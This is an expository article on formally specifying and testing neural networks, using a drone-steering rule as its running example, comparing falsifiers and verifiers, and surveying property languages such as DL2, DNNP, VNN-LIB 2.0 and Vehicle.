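# Testing neural networks against logical constraints: what can be specified and how far the tools scale

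## Testing a neural network against a written specification

Neural networks learn their behaviour from examples, and developers usually judge them by their score on further examples. To also test a network against a specification, a person writes a logical formula that states which inputs it covers and what the network must do on them. A tool then searches for an input that violates the formula. This method draws on software verification, where engineers state in logic what a program must do, and on research into adversarial attacks, which cause a network to make mistakes by slightly changing its input.

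In *DroNet*, Loquercio, Maqueda and colleagues (2018) trained a deep neural network (DNN) of the same name to fly a small drone through city streets using pictures from one forward-facing camera. For each picture, the network computes a steering angle and a probability that the drone is about to hit something. In *Reducing DNN Properties to Enable Falsification with Adversarial Attacks*, Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer (2021) wrote a rule that DroNet's steering angle must stay within 5 degrees of straight ahead whenever the collision probability is at most 0.1.

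The rule matters because the drone's controller sets a target speed of (1 − p) times the maximum, where p is the collision probability. When p is 0.1 or less, the target is at least 90% of maximum speed. An operator would want to know in advance if the drone might turn sharply at that speed with no obstacle detected.

In symbols the rule is

$$\forall x:\ \big(x \in [0,1]^{40000} \,\wedge\, N(x)_{\text{coll}} \le 0.1\big) \rightarrow -5^\circ \le N(x)_{\text{steer}} \le 5^\circ$$

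Here N is the network and x is a picture. DroNet takes greyscale pictures of 200 by 200 pixels, so x is a list of 40,000 numbers between 0 and 1. The sign ∀ means "for every", ∧ means "and", and the arrow means "implies".

Nearly every rule in this field has the same form, which researchers call a property: for every x, precondition(x) implies postcondition(N(x)). The precondition selects the inputs the rule applies to, and the postcondition constrains the network's outputs for those inputs. DroNet's rule has to be rearranged to fit this form, because its "if" part includes the collision probability, which is an output. The logically equivalent version has the precondition "x is a valid picture" and the postcondition "the collision probability is above 0.1, or the steering angle is within ±5 degrees."

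A single counterexample, or violation, disproves a claim about every x, so a tester negates the claim and searches for one. For DroNet, a counterexample is a valid picture for which the collision probability is at most 0.1 and the steering angle is below −5 or above 5 degrees. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) gives the general condition as P(x) ∧ ¬Q(f(x)), meaning that the precondition P is true of x and the postcondition Q is false of the output.

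A violation of the DroNet rule is weaker evidence of danger than it may sound. The precondition admits every possible picture, and *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) points out, of a similar rule, that most combinations of pixels are meaningless noise. The picture that violates the rule could therefore be one that no camera would record. The rule also covers only the network's output for a single picture, whereas the controller averages steering outputs over time and gives each new one only half the weight, so one bad frame is not enough to cause a swerve.

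### What a network computes

A neural network is a graph of simple arithmetic steps. Albarghouthi's smallest example takes one number x, computes 2x + 1, and then takes the larger of that and zero:

$$f(x) = \max(0,\ 2x+1)$$

A very small network might compute max(0, 2x + 1). For x = 3 the result is 7. For x = −2 the first step gives −3, which the second step replaces with 0. The 2 is a weight and the 1 is a bias, and training adjusts these numbers, which are called the network's parameters. The max(0, ·) step is a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Without a nonlinear step like this between its weighted sums, a network could compute only a single weighted sum, however many it stacked.

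Larger networks repeat the pattern in layers. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, write one layer as

$$z_i = \sigma_i(W_i z_{i-1} + b_i)$$

where z with index i − 1 is the list of numbers arriving from the layer before, W holds the weights, b the biases, and σ is the ReLU or a similar function. Each number in the resulting list is the value of one neuron. The input dimension is the count of numbers that enter at the start: 40,000 for DroNet, but only five for the ACAS Xu networks, a much-used benchmark in which small networks advise an aircraft how to turn to avoid another.

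Some papers measure a network's size in neurons and others in parameters, and the two counts can differ widely. The ACAS Xu networks have 300 neurons each but about 13,000 parameters, because every neuron has a separate weight for each neuron in the layer before it. DroNet has more neurons than parameters. Shriver and colleagues count more than 475,000 neurons, while Loquercio and colleagues count about 320,000 parameters. DroNet is a convolutional network, so it applies the same small set of weights at each position in the image and computes a new neuron each time.

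The controller can use DroNet's steering output once it is rescaled. A classifier instead computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class. A final step called softmax converts the logits into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each logit by the sum of all the exponentials. For example, logits of 2 and 1 become probabilities of about 0.73 and 0.27. Softmax preserves the order of the logits, so the predicted class is the one with the largest logit, written as argmax in formulas.

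The gradient measures how fast an output changes as each input number rises. For the toy network above, it is 2 when x is greater than −½, 0 when x is less than −½, and undefined at the corner, where x equals −½. Training uses gradients with respect to the parameters, while a tester keeps the parameters fixed and uses gradients with respect to the input. For DroNet's steering angle, that gives 40,000 numbers, one per pixel, which a search can use to choose which pixels to brighten and which to darken to push the angle past 5 degrees. Where the gradient is zero, as on the flat part of the toy function, it doesn't show which way to change the input. Computing these gradients requires access to the weights (white-box testing); a black-box tester can only run the network and look at its outputs.

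### Adversarial examples

The best-known violations concern classifiers. An adversarial example is an input x′ that lies close to a correctly classified input x and yet gets a different class. Nagisetty, Graves and colleagues (2023), in *CGDTest*, give the condition as

$$\|x - x'\|_p \le \epsilon \ \wedge\ \operatorname{argmax}(M(x)) \ne \operatorname{argmax}(M(x'))$$

where M is the network. The first half describes an ℓp ball, the set of all inputs within distance ε of x. The p selects the ruler. Under the ℓ∞ norm the distance is the largest change to any single coordinate, under ℓ1 it is the sum of all the changes, and under ℓ2 it is ordinary straight-line distance. The choice matters a good deal. Take a handwritten digit of 784 pixels and set ε to 0.1. The ℓ∞ ball then lets every pixel shift by 0.1 at once, while the ℓ1 ball allows a total change of 0.1 to share out among all 784.

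Local robustness means that every input in the ball around x gets the same class as x. An adversarial example x′ is therefore a counterexample to local robustness, and attack algorithms search only for violations of that property. DroNet's rule has no reference picture and no classes, so Shriver and colleagues had to convert it before standard attacks could work on it.

### What a labelled test set leaves out

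Loquercio and colleagues tested DroNet in the usual way, on held-out pictures with known answers. It classified 95.4% of the pictures in the collision test correctly, compared with 75.6% for always answering "no collision". Its root-mean-squared error on steering was 0.109, compared with 0.2129 for a baseline that always steers straight.

Those are respectable scores, but they don't measure whether the network satisfies the ±5-degree rule, which concerns both outputs on the same picture. The steering labels came from car footage and the collision labels from a camera on a bicycle's handlebars, so each score measures one output on its own set of pictures. A test set also covers only the pictures somebody collected and labelled, whereas a property can be tested on any input that meets its precondition, and it defines which outputs are acceptable. For example, a steering angle of 20 degrees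 with a collision probability of 0.05 breaks the rule, whatever the correct angle for that picture is.

A property covers very little of what people want from a network. The dummy that always steers straight and never predicts a collision satisfies the DroNet rule, but it would fly into a wall. Albarghouthi's explanation is that nobody can mathematically define tasks such as recognising a cat, which is why people train networks for them. Testers can specify only fragments of good behaviour, so developers need to check accuracy on labelled data as well as conformity to a property.

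### What each result means

Tools that check properties differ most in what their users can conclude from a result. In the toy network, for example, if the precondition is that x lies between 0 and 1, the output 2x + 1 ranges from 1 to 3.

Suppose the postcondition is "the output is at most 2.5". A falsifier, a tool that only searches for counterexamples, might start at x = 0.5, where the output is 2 and the postcondition holds. The gradient is positive, so the falsifier increases x. At x = 0.8 the output is 2.6, which violates the postcondition, and the search stops. Running the network once on this input is enough to confirm the violation.

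If the postcondition is changed to "the output is at most 3.5", which is true, the falsifier tries points until its time runs out and finds no counterexample. CGDTest, the gradient-based tool that Nagisetty and colleagues built, returns "incomplete" in this situation. The user would get the same result if the search had missed a violation in a small part of the input space, so failing to find a counterexample is not a proof, however long the search ran.

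A verifier can prove that a property holds by reasoning about all the permitted inputs together. For example, it can turn the network and the negated property into a system of constraints and show that the system has no solution. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always finds either a proof or a counterexample. But if a complete verifier reaches its time limit first, the user knows no more than after a failed search for a counterexample.

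Reachability methods pass the whole input region through the network, layer by layer, to compute the output region. For the toy network, the interval from 0 to 1 becomes the interval from 1 to 3, which lies below 3.5, so the property holds. *Global Optimization of Objective Functions Represented by ReLU Networks* (2020) describes the exact version, in which the property holds if and only if the true output region lies inside the allowed set. Exact reachability is therefore a form of complete verification. However, exact regions take a lot of computation, so many tools compute a looser region that is certain to contain the true one. Suppose such a tool computes the interval from 0 to 4. This proves that the output stays below 5. It doesn't prove that the output stays below 3.5, although that is true, because the approximation includes values between 3.5 and 4 that the network never produces.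 Liu and colleagues warn that a tool may label this case "violated" when the property is in fact true, so "unknown" is the safer label.

Many tools combine these methods, trying a quick search for a violation before attempting a proof. In the annual competition for these tools, a correct proof or counterexample earns ten points, "unknown" or a timeout earns nothing, and an incorrect result loses 150 points (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The organisers re-run every counterexample on a reference installation. They have no equally quick check for a proof, and requiring tools to submit proofs that others can verify remains a long-term goal.

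A result of "holds" is only as reliable as the software that produced it. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools had at least one result that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. Most of the eight had few such results, and the count does not separate false proofs from faulty counterexamples. One entrant, SobolBox, samples the network's outputs and returns "holds" when the range it has observed excludes a violation. Its developer describes these results as "high-confidence but unsound", since the search found no violation but did not prove that none exists. The competition includes a set of problems, SoundnessBench, built to expose this kind of error. Some of its properties have counterexamples planted where standard gradient attacks struggle to find them, so a tool that returns "holds" after a failed search will get them wrong.

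### Four aims that may conflict

Nagisetty and colleagues set three aims for a practical testing tool. It should let users state many kinds of property (expressibility), handle networks with millions of parameters (scalability), and work with many architectures (generality). They asked whether one method could meet all three without first translating the network into a symbolic form that is slow to analyse. Their tool gives up a fourth aim that also belongs on the list, the ability to prove that no violation exists (guarantees).

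As networks grow, the work of proving that they meet a specification tends to increase faster than the work of finding a violation, because a proof has to account for every permitted input, while a falsifier needs only one bad input. A verifier also needs a method for propagating a set of inputs, or a constraint, through each operation the network uses. A gradient search only has to run the network and differentiate it, which most architectures allow because training requires the same two steps. More expressive specifications can also make the search harder. An attack built for ℓp balls can exploit the ball's simple shape, for instance by moving an input that has left the ball directly back inside it, but an arbitrary formula may offer no such shortcut.

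In 2021, Shriver and colleagues wrote ten properties for the neural network DroNet, each setting a limit on steering for a range of collision probabilities. The four verifiers they tried found no violations because none supported DroNet's residual connections, which let a signal skip some layers. Two standard gradient attacks, run on the converted properties, found violations of all ten.

It is harder to say how much of that conflict is permanent. α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2026 competition, handles residual connections and transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. The competition's largest network had 138 million parameters and about 150,000 inputs, the same size as the largest model on which Nagisetty and colleagues ran their falsifier. However, the network's inclusion in the competition does not mean that the verifiers solved the problems involving it.

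## Languages for writing constraints on inputs and outputs

Before a tool can search for a violation of the DroNet rule, someone has to write the rule in a language the tool can parse. Researchers have designed several such languages since 2019, and most share a small core grammar. They differ in what else a formula may contain and in whether the user writes the rule itself or the condition for breaking it.

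### Terms, comparisons and connectives

The smallest unit of a constraint is a term, an expression whose value is a number. One pixel of the input is a term, and so are the constant 0.1 and DroNet's steering output. *DL2* (Fischer, Balunović and colleagues, 2019) defines a term as any real-valued function of the input and the network's weights that has a gradient almost everywhere, so users can write constraints on quantities that the network never computes. For example, CIFAR-100, a dataset of small pictures in 100 classes, has no class called "people", but the sum of the probabilities for baby, boy, girl, man and woman can serve as a term for it.

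A comparison joins two terms with a sign such as ≤, <, = or ≠, and is either true or false for a given input. The connectives "and", "or" and "not" combine comparisons into formulas. They can also express implication, because "if A then B" means the same as "not A, or B".

A language can even do without "not". The negation of a ≤ b is the comparison b < a. De Morgan's laws turn ¬(A ∧ B) into ¬A ∨ ¬B, and ¬(A ∨ B) into ¬A ∧ ¬B, where ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". Applying these steps repeatedly pushes each "not" inwards until it reaches a comparison and disappears. A violation of the DroNet rule then becomes

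$$x \in [0,1]^{40000}\ \wedge\ N(x)_{\text{coll}} \le 0.1\ \wedge\ \big(N(x)_{\text{steer}} < -5^\circ\ \vee\ N(x)_{\text{steer}} > 5^\circ\big)$$

Statements about classes can also be written as comparisons between scores. For a classifier with ten classes, "x gets class 9" means that each of the other nine classes has a lower score than class 9, which is nine comparisons joined with "and". Its negation is the nine opposite comparisons joined with "or".

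### Fragments, from weak to strong

A fragment is a part of a language that permits only certain constructions. The weakest useful fragment sets a lower and an upper bound on each input number, so the allowed inputs form a box. "Every pixel lies between 0 and 1" describes a box, and an ℓ∞ ball is also a box. The bounds on one pixel don't depend on the others, so a search that leaves the box can return by clipping each pixel separately. Some tools did not support even general boxes. In *DNNV*, Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer (2021) gathered the benchmarks of 13 verifiers and could not run one of them, MIPVerify, on two image benchmarks because it required a box with all sides equal.

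Linear inequalities, of the form a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ ≤ b, let the input numbers trade off against one another. One such inequality can require that a picture's average brightness be at least 0.3. Several of them joined with "and" enclose a region with flat faces, called a polytope. The ℓ1 ball is a polytope, but an awkward one to write out. With two pixels it takes four inequalities,

$$\pm(x_1 - c_1) \pm (x_2 - c_2) \le \epsilon$$

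one for each choice of signs, where c is the centre of the ball. With n pixels it takes 2ⁿ, which for a handwritten digit of 784 pixels is more than any computer could store. A language with absolute values avoids the problem.

Allowing "or" between linear inequalities makes it possible to describe regions made of separate pieces, such as DroNet turning too far left or too far right. Many solvers handle "or" by rewriting the formula in disjunctive normal form, an "or" of several "ands", and treating each "and" as a separate problem. DroNet's violation gives two problems, but the number can grow quickly. Fischer and colleagues wrote a constraint for CIFAR-100 requiring each of 20 groups of classes to have a probability either very close to 0 or very close to 1. In disjunctive normal form, that is 2²⁰ cases, a little over a million. Most are impossible because the probabilities add up to 1,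 but a tool still has to rule them out.

A more expressive language allows any differentiable function in place of the linear sums. It can express an ℓ2 ball, Σ(xᵢ − cᵢ)² ≤ ε², or a bound on the entropy of the output probabilities in one line. A gradient search can use such a function directly, but a verifier needs a way to bound its values.

Two further extensions let formulas refer to more things, even in a language limited to linear arithmetic. The first lets a formula refer to neurons inside the network. The second lets it refer to several networks, or to one network on several inputs. The second is needed for constraints such as "the retrained DroNet never steers more than 2 degrees away from the old one on the same picture", which involves two networks, and "a higher reading on this sensor never lowers the output", which involves one network and two inputs.

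The most expressive constraints use nested quantifiers. Two quantifiers of the same kind in a row, as in "for every x and every x′", add nothing new because they amount to a single "for every" over a longer list of numbers. Constraints that mix "for every" with "there exists" are harder to test. For example, a constraint might require that for every blurred digit there exists a change in brightness, within some limit, that makes the network read it correctly. A digit violates this constraint if every permitted change fails, and proving that is itself a verification problem. A falsifier's counterexample therefore can't be confirmed by running the network once, the quick check that normally makes falsifiers trustworthy.

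### Describing the input to find: DL2 and CGDTest

DL2, the system that Fischer and colleagues built, has a query language modelled on the database language SQL. A query that looks for a picture on which two digit classifiers disagree could read:

```
find i[28, 28]
where i in [0, 1],
      class(NN1(i)) = 3,
      class(NN2(i)) = 5
```

The "find" clause names the unknown and gives its shape, and the "where" clause lists the conditions it must meet, with commas meaning "and". An optional "init" clause sets the starting values. An optional "return" clause specifies something to compute from the answer, such as the generated image when the unknown is the input to an image generator.

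The published examples cover most of the fragments above. In one, the top nine rows of the picture must equal those of a given handwritten nine, and two networks must classify the whole picture differently. In another, the picture must be within a set distance of a given picture of a deer, the network must still classify it as a deer, and one particular neuron must output zero. For a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, the shorthand "i in [0, 255]" stands for 6,144 separate comparisons.

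A DL2 query describes the input the user hopes to find. To test the DroNet rule, the user therefore has to write its negation by hand in the "where" clause.

CGDTest also lets the user write a logical formula describing the input to search for. For example, Nagisetty and colleagues define an adversarial example with a two-part formula, one part containing a norm and the other an argmax. The user can add further requirements on x′ to this formula. Because CGDTest follows gradients, as DL2 does, its formulas can include norms and other smooth functions that a linear solver can't handle.

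### Stating the rule: DNNP

Shriver and colleagues started from a practical nuisance. The 13 verifiers they surveyed had few input formats in common, and two of them, Reluplex and Neurify, had their properties hard-coded, so that a new kind of property meant new program code. Their framework, DNNV, takes a network, a property and the name of a verifier, and translates the first two into whatever that verifier reads. The user writes the property in DNNP, a language embedded in Python. The DroNet rule looks roughly like this, if the network returns the steering angle in degrees followed by the collision probability:

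```
from dnnv.properties import *
N = Network("N")

Forall(x, Implies(
    And(0 <= x <= 1, N(x)[0, 1] <= 0.1),
    -5 <= N(x)[0, 0] <= 5))
```

The user writes the rule that the network should satisfy, and DNNV negates it. The user can also leave a number unspecified, such as the radius of a ball, and supply it on the command line.

Because the language is embedded in Python, a specification can import the code that prepared the training data. This is useful because networks often take rescaled inputs. For Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures, Shriver and colleagues subtract 0.2860 from each pixel and divide by 0.3530. For a network trained on such data, a valid pixel lies between about −0.81 and 2.02, so a specification that used the range 0 to 1 would test a different set of pictures.

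### VNN-LIB 1.0 and its four defects

The annual verification competition distributes its properties in VNN-LIB, a low-level format meant for programs to exchange. Each problem consists of a VNN-LIB file with the constraints and a separate file with the network in ONNX, a standard format that the common machine-learning libraries can export. In version 1.0, variables starting with X stand for the network's inputs and those starting with Y stand for its outputs. The VNN-LIB file is a list of assertions about these variables, such as (assert (<= Y0 Y1)).

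*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) identifies four defects in the earlier version of the language. It had no formal grammar, and solver developers implemented incompatible variants. It also assumed one network with one input and one output, so people who wanted to compare two networks had to merge them into a single ONNX file first. The merged file does not show which parts are copies of each other, so a solver cannot reuse results from one copy on the other. The solver also checks the merged file rather than the files people deploy.

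Version 1.0 also lacked numeric types, so a file could not record whether the user meant the rounded numbers that deployed networks compute with or the exact numbers that many solvers use. Finally, it had no formal semantics, that is, no mathematical definition of what a file means. Without one, nobody can prove that a solver answers a query correctly, or that a program that simplifies a file preserves its meaning.

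### VNN-LIB 2.0

Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced the new version on 14 December 2025, and the paper by Roy and colleagues sets out the theory behind it. A file now has a version number, then one or more network declarations, then the assertions. Without the line for the version, the DroNet rule becomes:

```
(declare-network dronet
  (declare-input  X float32 [1,200,200])
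  (declare-output Y float32 [1,2]))

(assert (>= X[0,0,0] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[0,0,0] 1.0))
; ... two such lines for each of the other 39,999 pixels

(assert (<= Y[0,1] 0.1))
(assert (or (< Y[0,0] -5.0) (> Y[0,0] 5.0)))
```

The assertions contain no quantifiers. A single "does an input exist?" governs the whole file. If M is the set of networks and A the set of assertions, the file means

$$\exists X.\ \bigwedge_{a \in A} [\![a]\!]_{M,X}$$

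or in words: is there an input for which all the assertions are true at once? A solver that finds one returns it, and it is a counterexample to the rule. If the solver proves that there is none ("unsatisfiable"), the rule holds. The user has to remember this reversal. Somebody who writes the postcondition where its negation belongs will get an input that obeys the rule and may take it for a violation.

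The VNN-LIB file requires the user to write far more than the DNNP version does. It includes the network's shape and number type, the negation, and 80,000 separate bounds, because every assertion has to refer to individual numbers. DNNP needs one short comparison for all the pixels, but it doesn't specify the arithmetic, whereas float32 in the VNN-LIB file defines exactly which numbers a solver must reason about. A DNNP file can also depend on Python packages and downloaded datasets, so its meaning can change when they do. In both languages, the user has to know that the steering angle comes first and is in degrees. Swapping the indices 0 and 1 would leave both files grammatical, but they would describe the wrong rule.

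A declaration can list several inputs and outputs. One of the paper's examples takes a picture and data about the picture, and returns a bounding box and class scores. Users choose the names, and solvers match them to the ONNX file by order. A query therefore still works when somebody re-exports the network with new internal names, but two inputs of the same shape and type can be swapped without any error message.

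To constrain a hidden layer, the user adds a "declare-hidden" line containing the name of the layer's output in the ONNX file. The query then depends on internal names, so re-exporting the network may break the query.

For several networks, the user writes several declarations and can state how they are related. The following query looks for a picture on which a retrained DroNet steers more than 2 degrees away from the old one:

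```
(declare-network old
  (declare-input  A float32 [1,200,200])
  (declare-output B float32 [1,2]))
(declare-network new (isomorphic-to old)
  (declare-input  C float32 [1,200,200])
  (declare-output D float32 [1,2]))

(assert (== A[0,0,0] C[0,0,0]))
; ... one such line for each other pixel, plus the bounds

(assert (or (> (- B[0,0] D[0,0]) 2.0)
            (> (- D[0,0] B[0,0]) 2.0)))
```

The phrase "isomorphic-to" means that two networks have the same graph of operations but may have different weights. The phrase "equal-to" means that both names refer to the same model file, which users need when comparing one network's outputs on two inputs. Either phrase lets a solver apply what it has deduced about one network to the other. Roy and colleagues expect this to improve efficiency drastically, but they report no measurements of the improvement.

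The typing rules for "equal-to" are stricter than those for "isomorphic-to". With "equal-to", the linked networks must have inputs and outputs of the same shape and number type, and any declared hidden layers that share a name must also match in both respects. With "isomorphic-to", only the shapes of the inputs and outputs must match. The looser rule suits quantised networks, which are copies that store their numbers in a coarser format to save memory. But the standard also forbids comparing terms of different types. If the quantised copy's outputs have a different type from the original's, no assertion can compare them directly, which is most likely what the user wanted to do. Declaring everything as "real" avoids this problem.

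### Rounding, and the type "real"

A property proved in exact arithmetic can fail when the network runs, because of rounding. For example, a network might have two neurons that compute x + 1 and x, and output the first minus the second. In exact arithmetic the output is always 1, so a solver that uses real numbers can prove that it never falls below 0.5. But the 32-bit floating-point format that most networks use cannot store 16,777,217 and rounds it to 16,777,216, so the running network outputs 0 when x = 16,777,216.

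Many existing solvers reason in exact arithmetic, so requiring them to model floating-point rounding would have excluded them from the standard. Roy and colleagues instead made the simplification explicit. A user who declares every input and output as "real" lets the solver treat the network as a function on real numbers, and accepts that the answer may be wrong for the deployed version. If the user declares them as float32, the solver may not make this simplification. The choice mainly affects proofs, since counterexamples are easy to re-check.

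A formal definition of VNN-LIB must also account for ONNX's lack of a formal semantics. A working group formed in 2024 to write one for part of ONNX, but it had announced no release date when Roy and colleagues wrote their paper. They instead define VNN-LIB relative to an interface they call a network theory, which lists what any network format must supply, including its number types, the function each model computes, and the meaning of ≤ and + on its numbers. Adding a number type to ONNX would therefore not require redefining VNN-LIB. They also wrote the whole definition in Agda, a programming language in which a computer checks proofs, to rule out internal contradictions. A query is still only as precise as the account of ONNX supplied through the interface, and two solvers could round the same operation differently.

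### Vehicle

Vehicle is a high-level language with a compiler. It is functional, meaning that a specification consists of definitions of functions, and typed, meaning that each definition states what kind of data it takes and returns. In the tutorial for Vehicle, the type "Tensor Real [5]" describes the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network. The DroNet rule would look like this:

```
@network
dronet : Tensor Real [200, 200] -> Tensor Real [2]

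valid x = forall i j . 0 <= x ! i ! j <= 1

@property
steady : Bool
steady = forall x . valid x and dronet x ! 1 <= 0.1 =>
                    -5 <= dronet x ! 0 <= 5
```

The exclamation mark selects one entry of a list. DroNet's type specifies that it returns two numbers, so the compiler can reject a specification that refers to a third. The user writes the rule with its "forall", as in DNNP, and supplies the network file only at compile time. According to Vehicle's *Verifying a specification*, one command takes the specification, the network, any datasets and parameters, and the choice of verifier.

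In mid-June 2026, the newest numbered version in Vehicle's documentation was 0.25.1, dated 3 June. Vehicle's compiler can turn a specification into a loss function for training a network, or into queries for a verifier. The README lists Marabou as the supported verifier. The compiler can also export a verified specification to an interactive theorem prover, a program that helps people write proofs and checks each step. Vehicle's *Exporting a specification to an ITP* gives Agda and Rocq as targets, and the README adds Isabelle.

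The export is useful when the network is one part of a larger system. In one of the project's examples, a network steers a simple model of a car in a crosswind, with noisy sensors. A verifier can prove a bound on the network's output, but whether the car stays on the road also depends on how the car moves, and that part is handled in a theorem prover. The exported code stays linked to the network file, so if the network changes, checking the larger proof produces an error.

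### What a grammar accepts and what a solver can handle

A formula can be grammatical and still be of no use to the tool that receives it. The languages differ widely in this respect.

| Language | What the user writes | What the grammar accepts | What the tool behind it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DL2 | The input to find | Any terms with gradients; several networks; hidden neurons | A useful gradient |
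| DNNP | The rule | Most common Python expressions | Linear inequalities, for DNNV's rewriting |
| CGDTest | The input to find | Logical constraints, including norms and argmax | A useful gradient |
| VNN-LIB 1.0 | The violation | Sums and products over one input and one output | Depends on the solver |
| VNN-LIB 2.0 | The violation | The same arithmetic; several networks; hidden layers; number types | Depends on the solver, which reports what it supports |
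| Vehicle | The rule | Typed functions, quantifiers, several networks | Queries that the verifier can answer |

The gap between what users can write and what the tools can convert is clearest in DNNP. Its grammar allows arbitrary Python, but the procedure that Shriver and colleagues use to convert a property for a verifier assumes that every constraint is a linear inequality. A user can therefore write an ℓ2 ball in DNNP, but the conversion has no rule for it.

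Quantifiers cause a similar gap in Vehicle. A VNN-LIB query has one "exists" at the front, so it can express the negation of a plain "for every" rule. No single query can represent a rule of the form "for every x there exists a y", because the negation of that rule still contains a "for every".

VNN-LIB 2.0 permits products of variables, such as (* X[0,0] X[0,0]), so a user can write an ℓ2 ball as a sum of squares. Solvers do not have to support these products, because Roy and colleagues wanted developers to be able to adopt the new format without first adding nonlinear arithmetic, hidden layers or multiple networks. The standard defines named subsets of the language, and each conforming solver has a command that reports which subsets it supports, since support can vary by solver and release. The VNN-LIB Solver Database installs each registered solver, runs this command and stores the result.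 Its example search finds solvers that handle both polynomial arithmetic and convolutions. Searching the database first helps a user with a quadratic property find a solver that accepts it.

If users can't find a suitable solver, they can move the multiplication into the network by adding a step that computes the product and returns it as an extra output. The constraint on that output is then linear. Some solvers can reason about products inside a network even if they reject them in a query. For instance, α,β-CROWN handles transformers, whose attention layers multiply computed values. The drawback, which Roy and colleagues also raise against merged networks, is that the file under test is no longer the file in use.

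### Low-level formats and high-level languages

A low-level exchange format is useful partly because it reduces the number of converters needed. Connecting ten front ends directly to ten solvers takes a hundred converters, while a shared format takes twenty. Before such a format existed, ACAS Xu came with a custom version of Reluplex for each property, and no other verifier had used a driving benchmark made for Neurify, which Shriver and colleagues blame on the benchmark's format. They counted 223 pairs of verifier and benchmark that could in principle work together. DNNV raised the number of pairs in which the verifier could run on the benchmark, whether or not it solved anything, from 68 to 166. Some of this gain came from simplifying networks and rewriting properties, which a file format alone doesn't do.

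A small language is also easier to implement and reason about. Daggitt reports that the new VNN-LIB parsers ran between 2 and 1,000 times faster than those in some existing solvers. The VNN-LIB Python package can convert a new-style query into the form that earlier competitions used, so developers don't have to rewrite their solvers. Other front ends already produce VNN-LIB files. CAISAR, a platform for specifying and checking machine-learning programs, has done so for two solvers since 2023.

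Almost nobody argues that people should write in this format directly. In slides for a talk on these low-level queries, Daggitt (2026), who helped to design both VNN-LIB 2.0 and Vehicle, wrote that "nobody wants to write these by hand!" One reason is the number of bounds, such as the 80,000 for DroNet, although a short script could print them. A more serious reason is that engineers think in degrees and metres, while the network takes and returns rescaled numbers. A result about the rescaled numbers is of little use until someone connects it to the quantities they stand for. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, who develop Vehicle, call this missing connection the embedding gap. In a high-level language, the user can define the rescaling once, as a function, and write the rule in degrees.

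Cordeiro and colleagues describe separate pipelines for training networks to satisfy a property and for verifying them. Only the verification pipeline has a formal language for properties. Researchers state properties informally for training, so a developer may train a network on one version of a rule and verify it against another. Compiling a single Vehicle specification into both a loss function and verifier queries removes that source of error.

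The compiler adds a new source of error, however. If it mistranslates a rule, the solver checks the wrong property, and a result of "holds" doesn't reveal the mistake. The formal semantics of VNN-LIB 2.0 makes it possible to prove a compiler correct, because it defines what the compiler's output means. Roy and colleagues offer their Agda version of the semantics as a foundation for such proofs. Until someone proves the compiler in use correct, a counterexample is easier to trust than a result of "holds", since a user can check the counterexample against the original rule.

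## Which properties can be expressed

The DroNet rule constrains one network's outputs on one picture at a time. Many useful rules compare outputs, such as a network's outputs before and after retraining, or its outputs for two loan applicants who differ only in income. To test these rules with most tools, someone has to build a larger network out of copies of the original.

### Rules about a single run

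A reachability property requires the outputs for a region of inputs X to stay inside a region Y:

$$\forall x \in X:\ N(x) \in Y$$

The DroNet rule is of this kind. Shriver and colleagues call a property global if its precondition admits every valid input, as DroNet's does, and local if the precondition selects part of the input space. Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues (2021), in *SpecRepair*, use a local one from ACAS Xu as a running example:

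$$\rho \ge 55947.691 \,\wedge\, v_{\text{own}} \ge 1145 \,\wedge\, v_{\text{int}} \le 60 \ \rightarrow\ y_1 \le 1500$$

Here ρ is the distance to the other aircraft, v_own is the speed of the aircraft carrying the network, v_int is the other aircraft's speed, and y₁ is the score for the advice "clear of conflict". The network recommends the advice with the lowest score, so the rule limits how strongly it can reject "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and slow. This rule can be stated with a box and one linear inequality. For the same inputs, a second rule forbids "clear of conflict" from having the highest of the five scores. The second rule needs an "or", because it holds if any one of the other four scores is at least as high.

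Local robustness has a similar form. If c is the class of a reference input x, the rule is

$$\forall x':\ \|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon \ \rightarrow\ N(x')_c \ge N(x')_j \ \text{ for every class } j$$

A box and comparisons between outputs are enough here too. The tester knows c in advance, so checking a counterexample takes only one run. The rule's strictness depends on ε, which papers do not always report consistently. For example, Nagisetty and colleagues give 0.2 in their main text and 0.02 in their appendix.

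A tester can use linear inequalities to replace the ball with other shapes. Shriver and colleagues list one benchmark that allows changes in a picture's brightness or contrast, another that limits how far the noise on one pixel may differ from the noise on its neighbours, and a third that covers the line segment between a picture and an adversarial example.

### Rules that compare runs

Suppose that a bank's network refuses an applicant, whose income then falls. Christakis, Eniser and colleagues (2023), in *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models*, use the rule that the network should still refuse:

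$$\text{refuse}(x) \,\wedge\, x'_{\text{inc}} \le x_{\text{inc}} \,\wedge\, \bigwedge_{i \ne \text{inc}} x'_i = x_i \ \rightarrow\ \text{refuse}(x')$$

It takes two runs to break this rule, one in which the network refuses an applicant and one in which it accepts the same applicant with less money. A rule that k runs together can break is called a k-safety property, so this one is 2-safety. The rule "the network refuses anyone with no income" is 1-safety, like every property above, because a single run can break it.

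Christakis and colleagues give examples for several kinds of data. A network that reads a blurred digit correctly should also read the sharp original correctly. Adding complaints to a hotel review should not make a network rate the review as more positive. The blurred-digit rule fits the linear fragment if the blur is a fixed filter, because each blurred pixel is then a weighted sum of the original ones. No comparable formula exists for adding complaints, so a program has to construct the second input.

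The loan rule is a case of monotonicity, which requires an output k never to fall when an input i rises and everything else stays the same:

$$x'_i \ge x_i \,\wedge\, \bigwedge_{j \ne i} x'_j = x_j \ \rightarrow\ N(x')_k \ge N(x)_k$$

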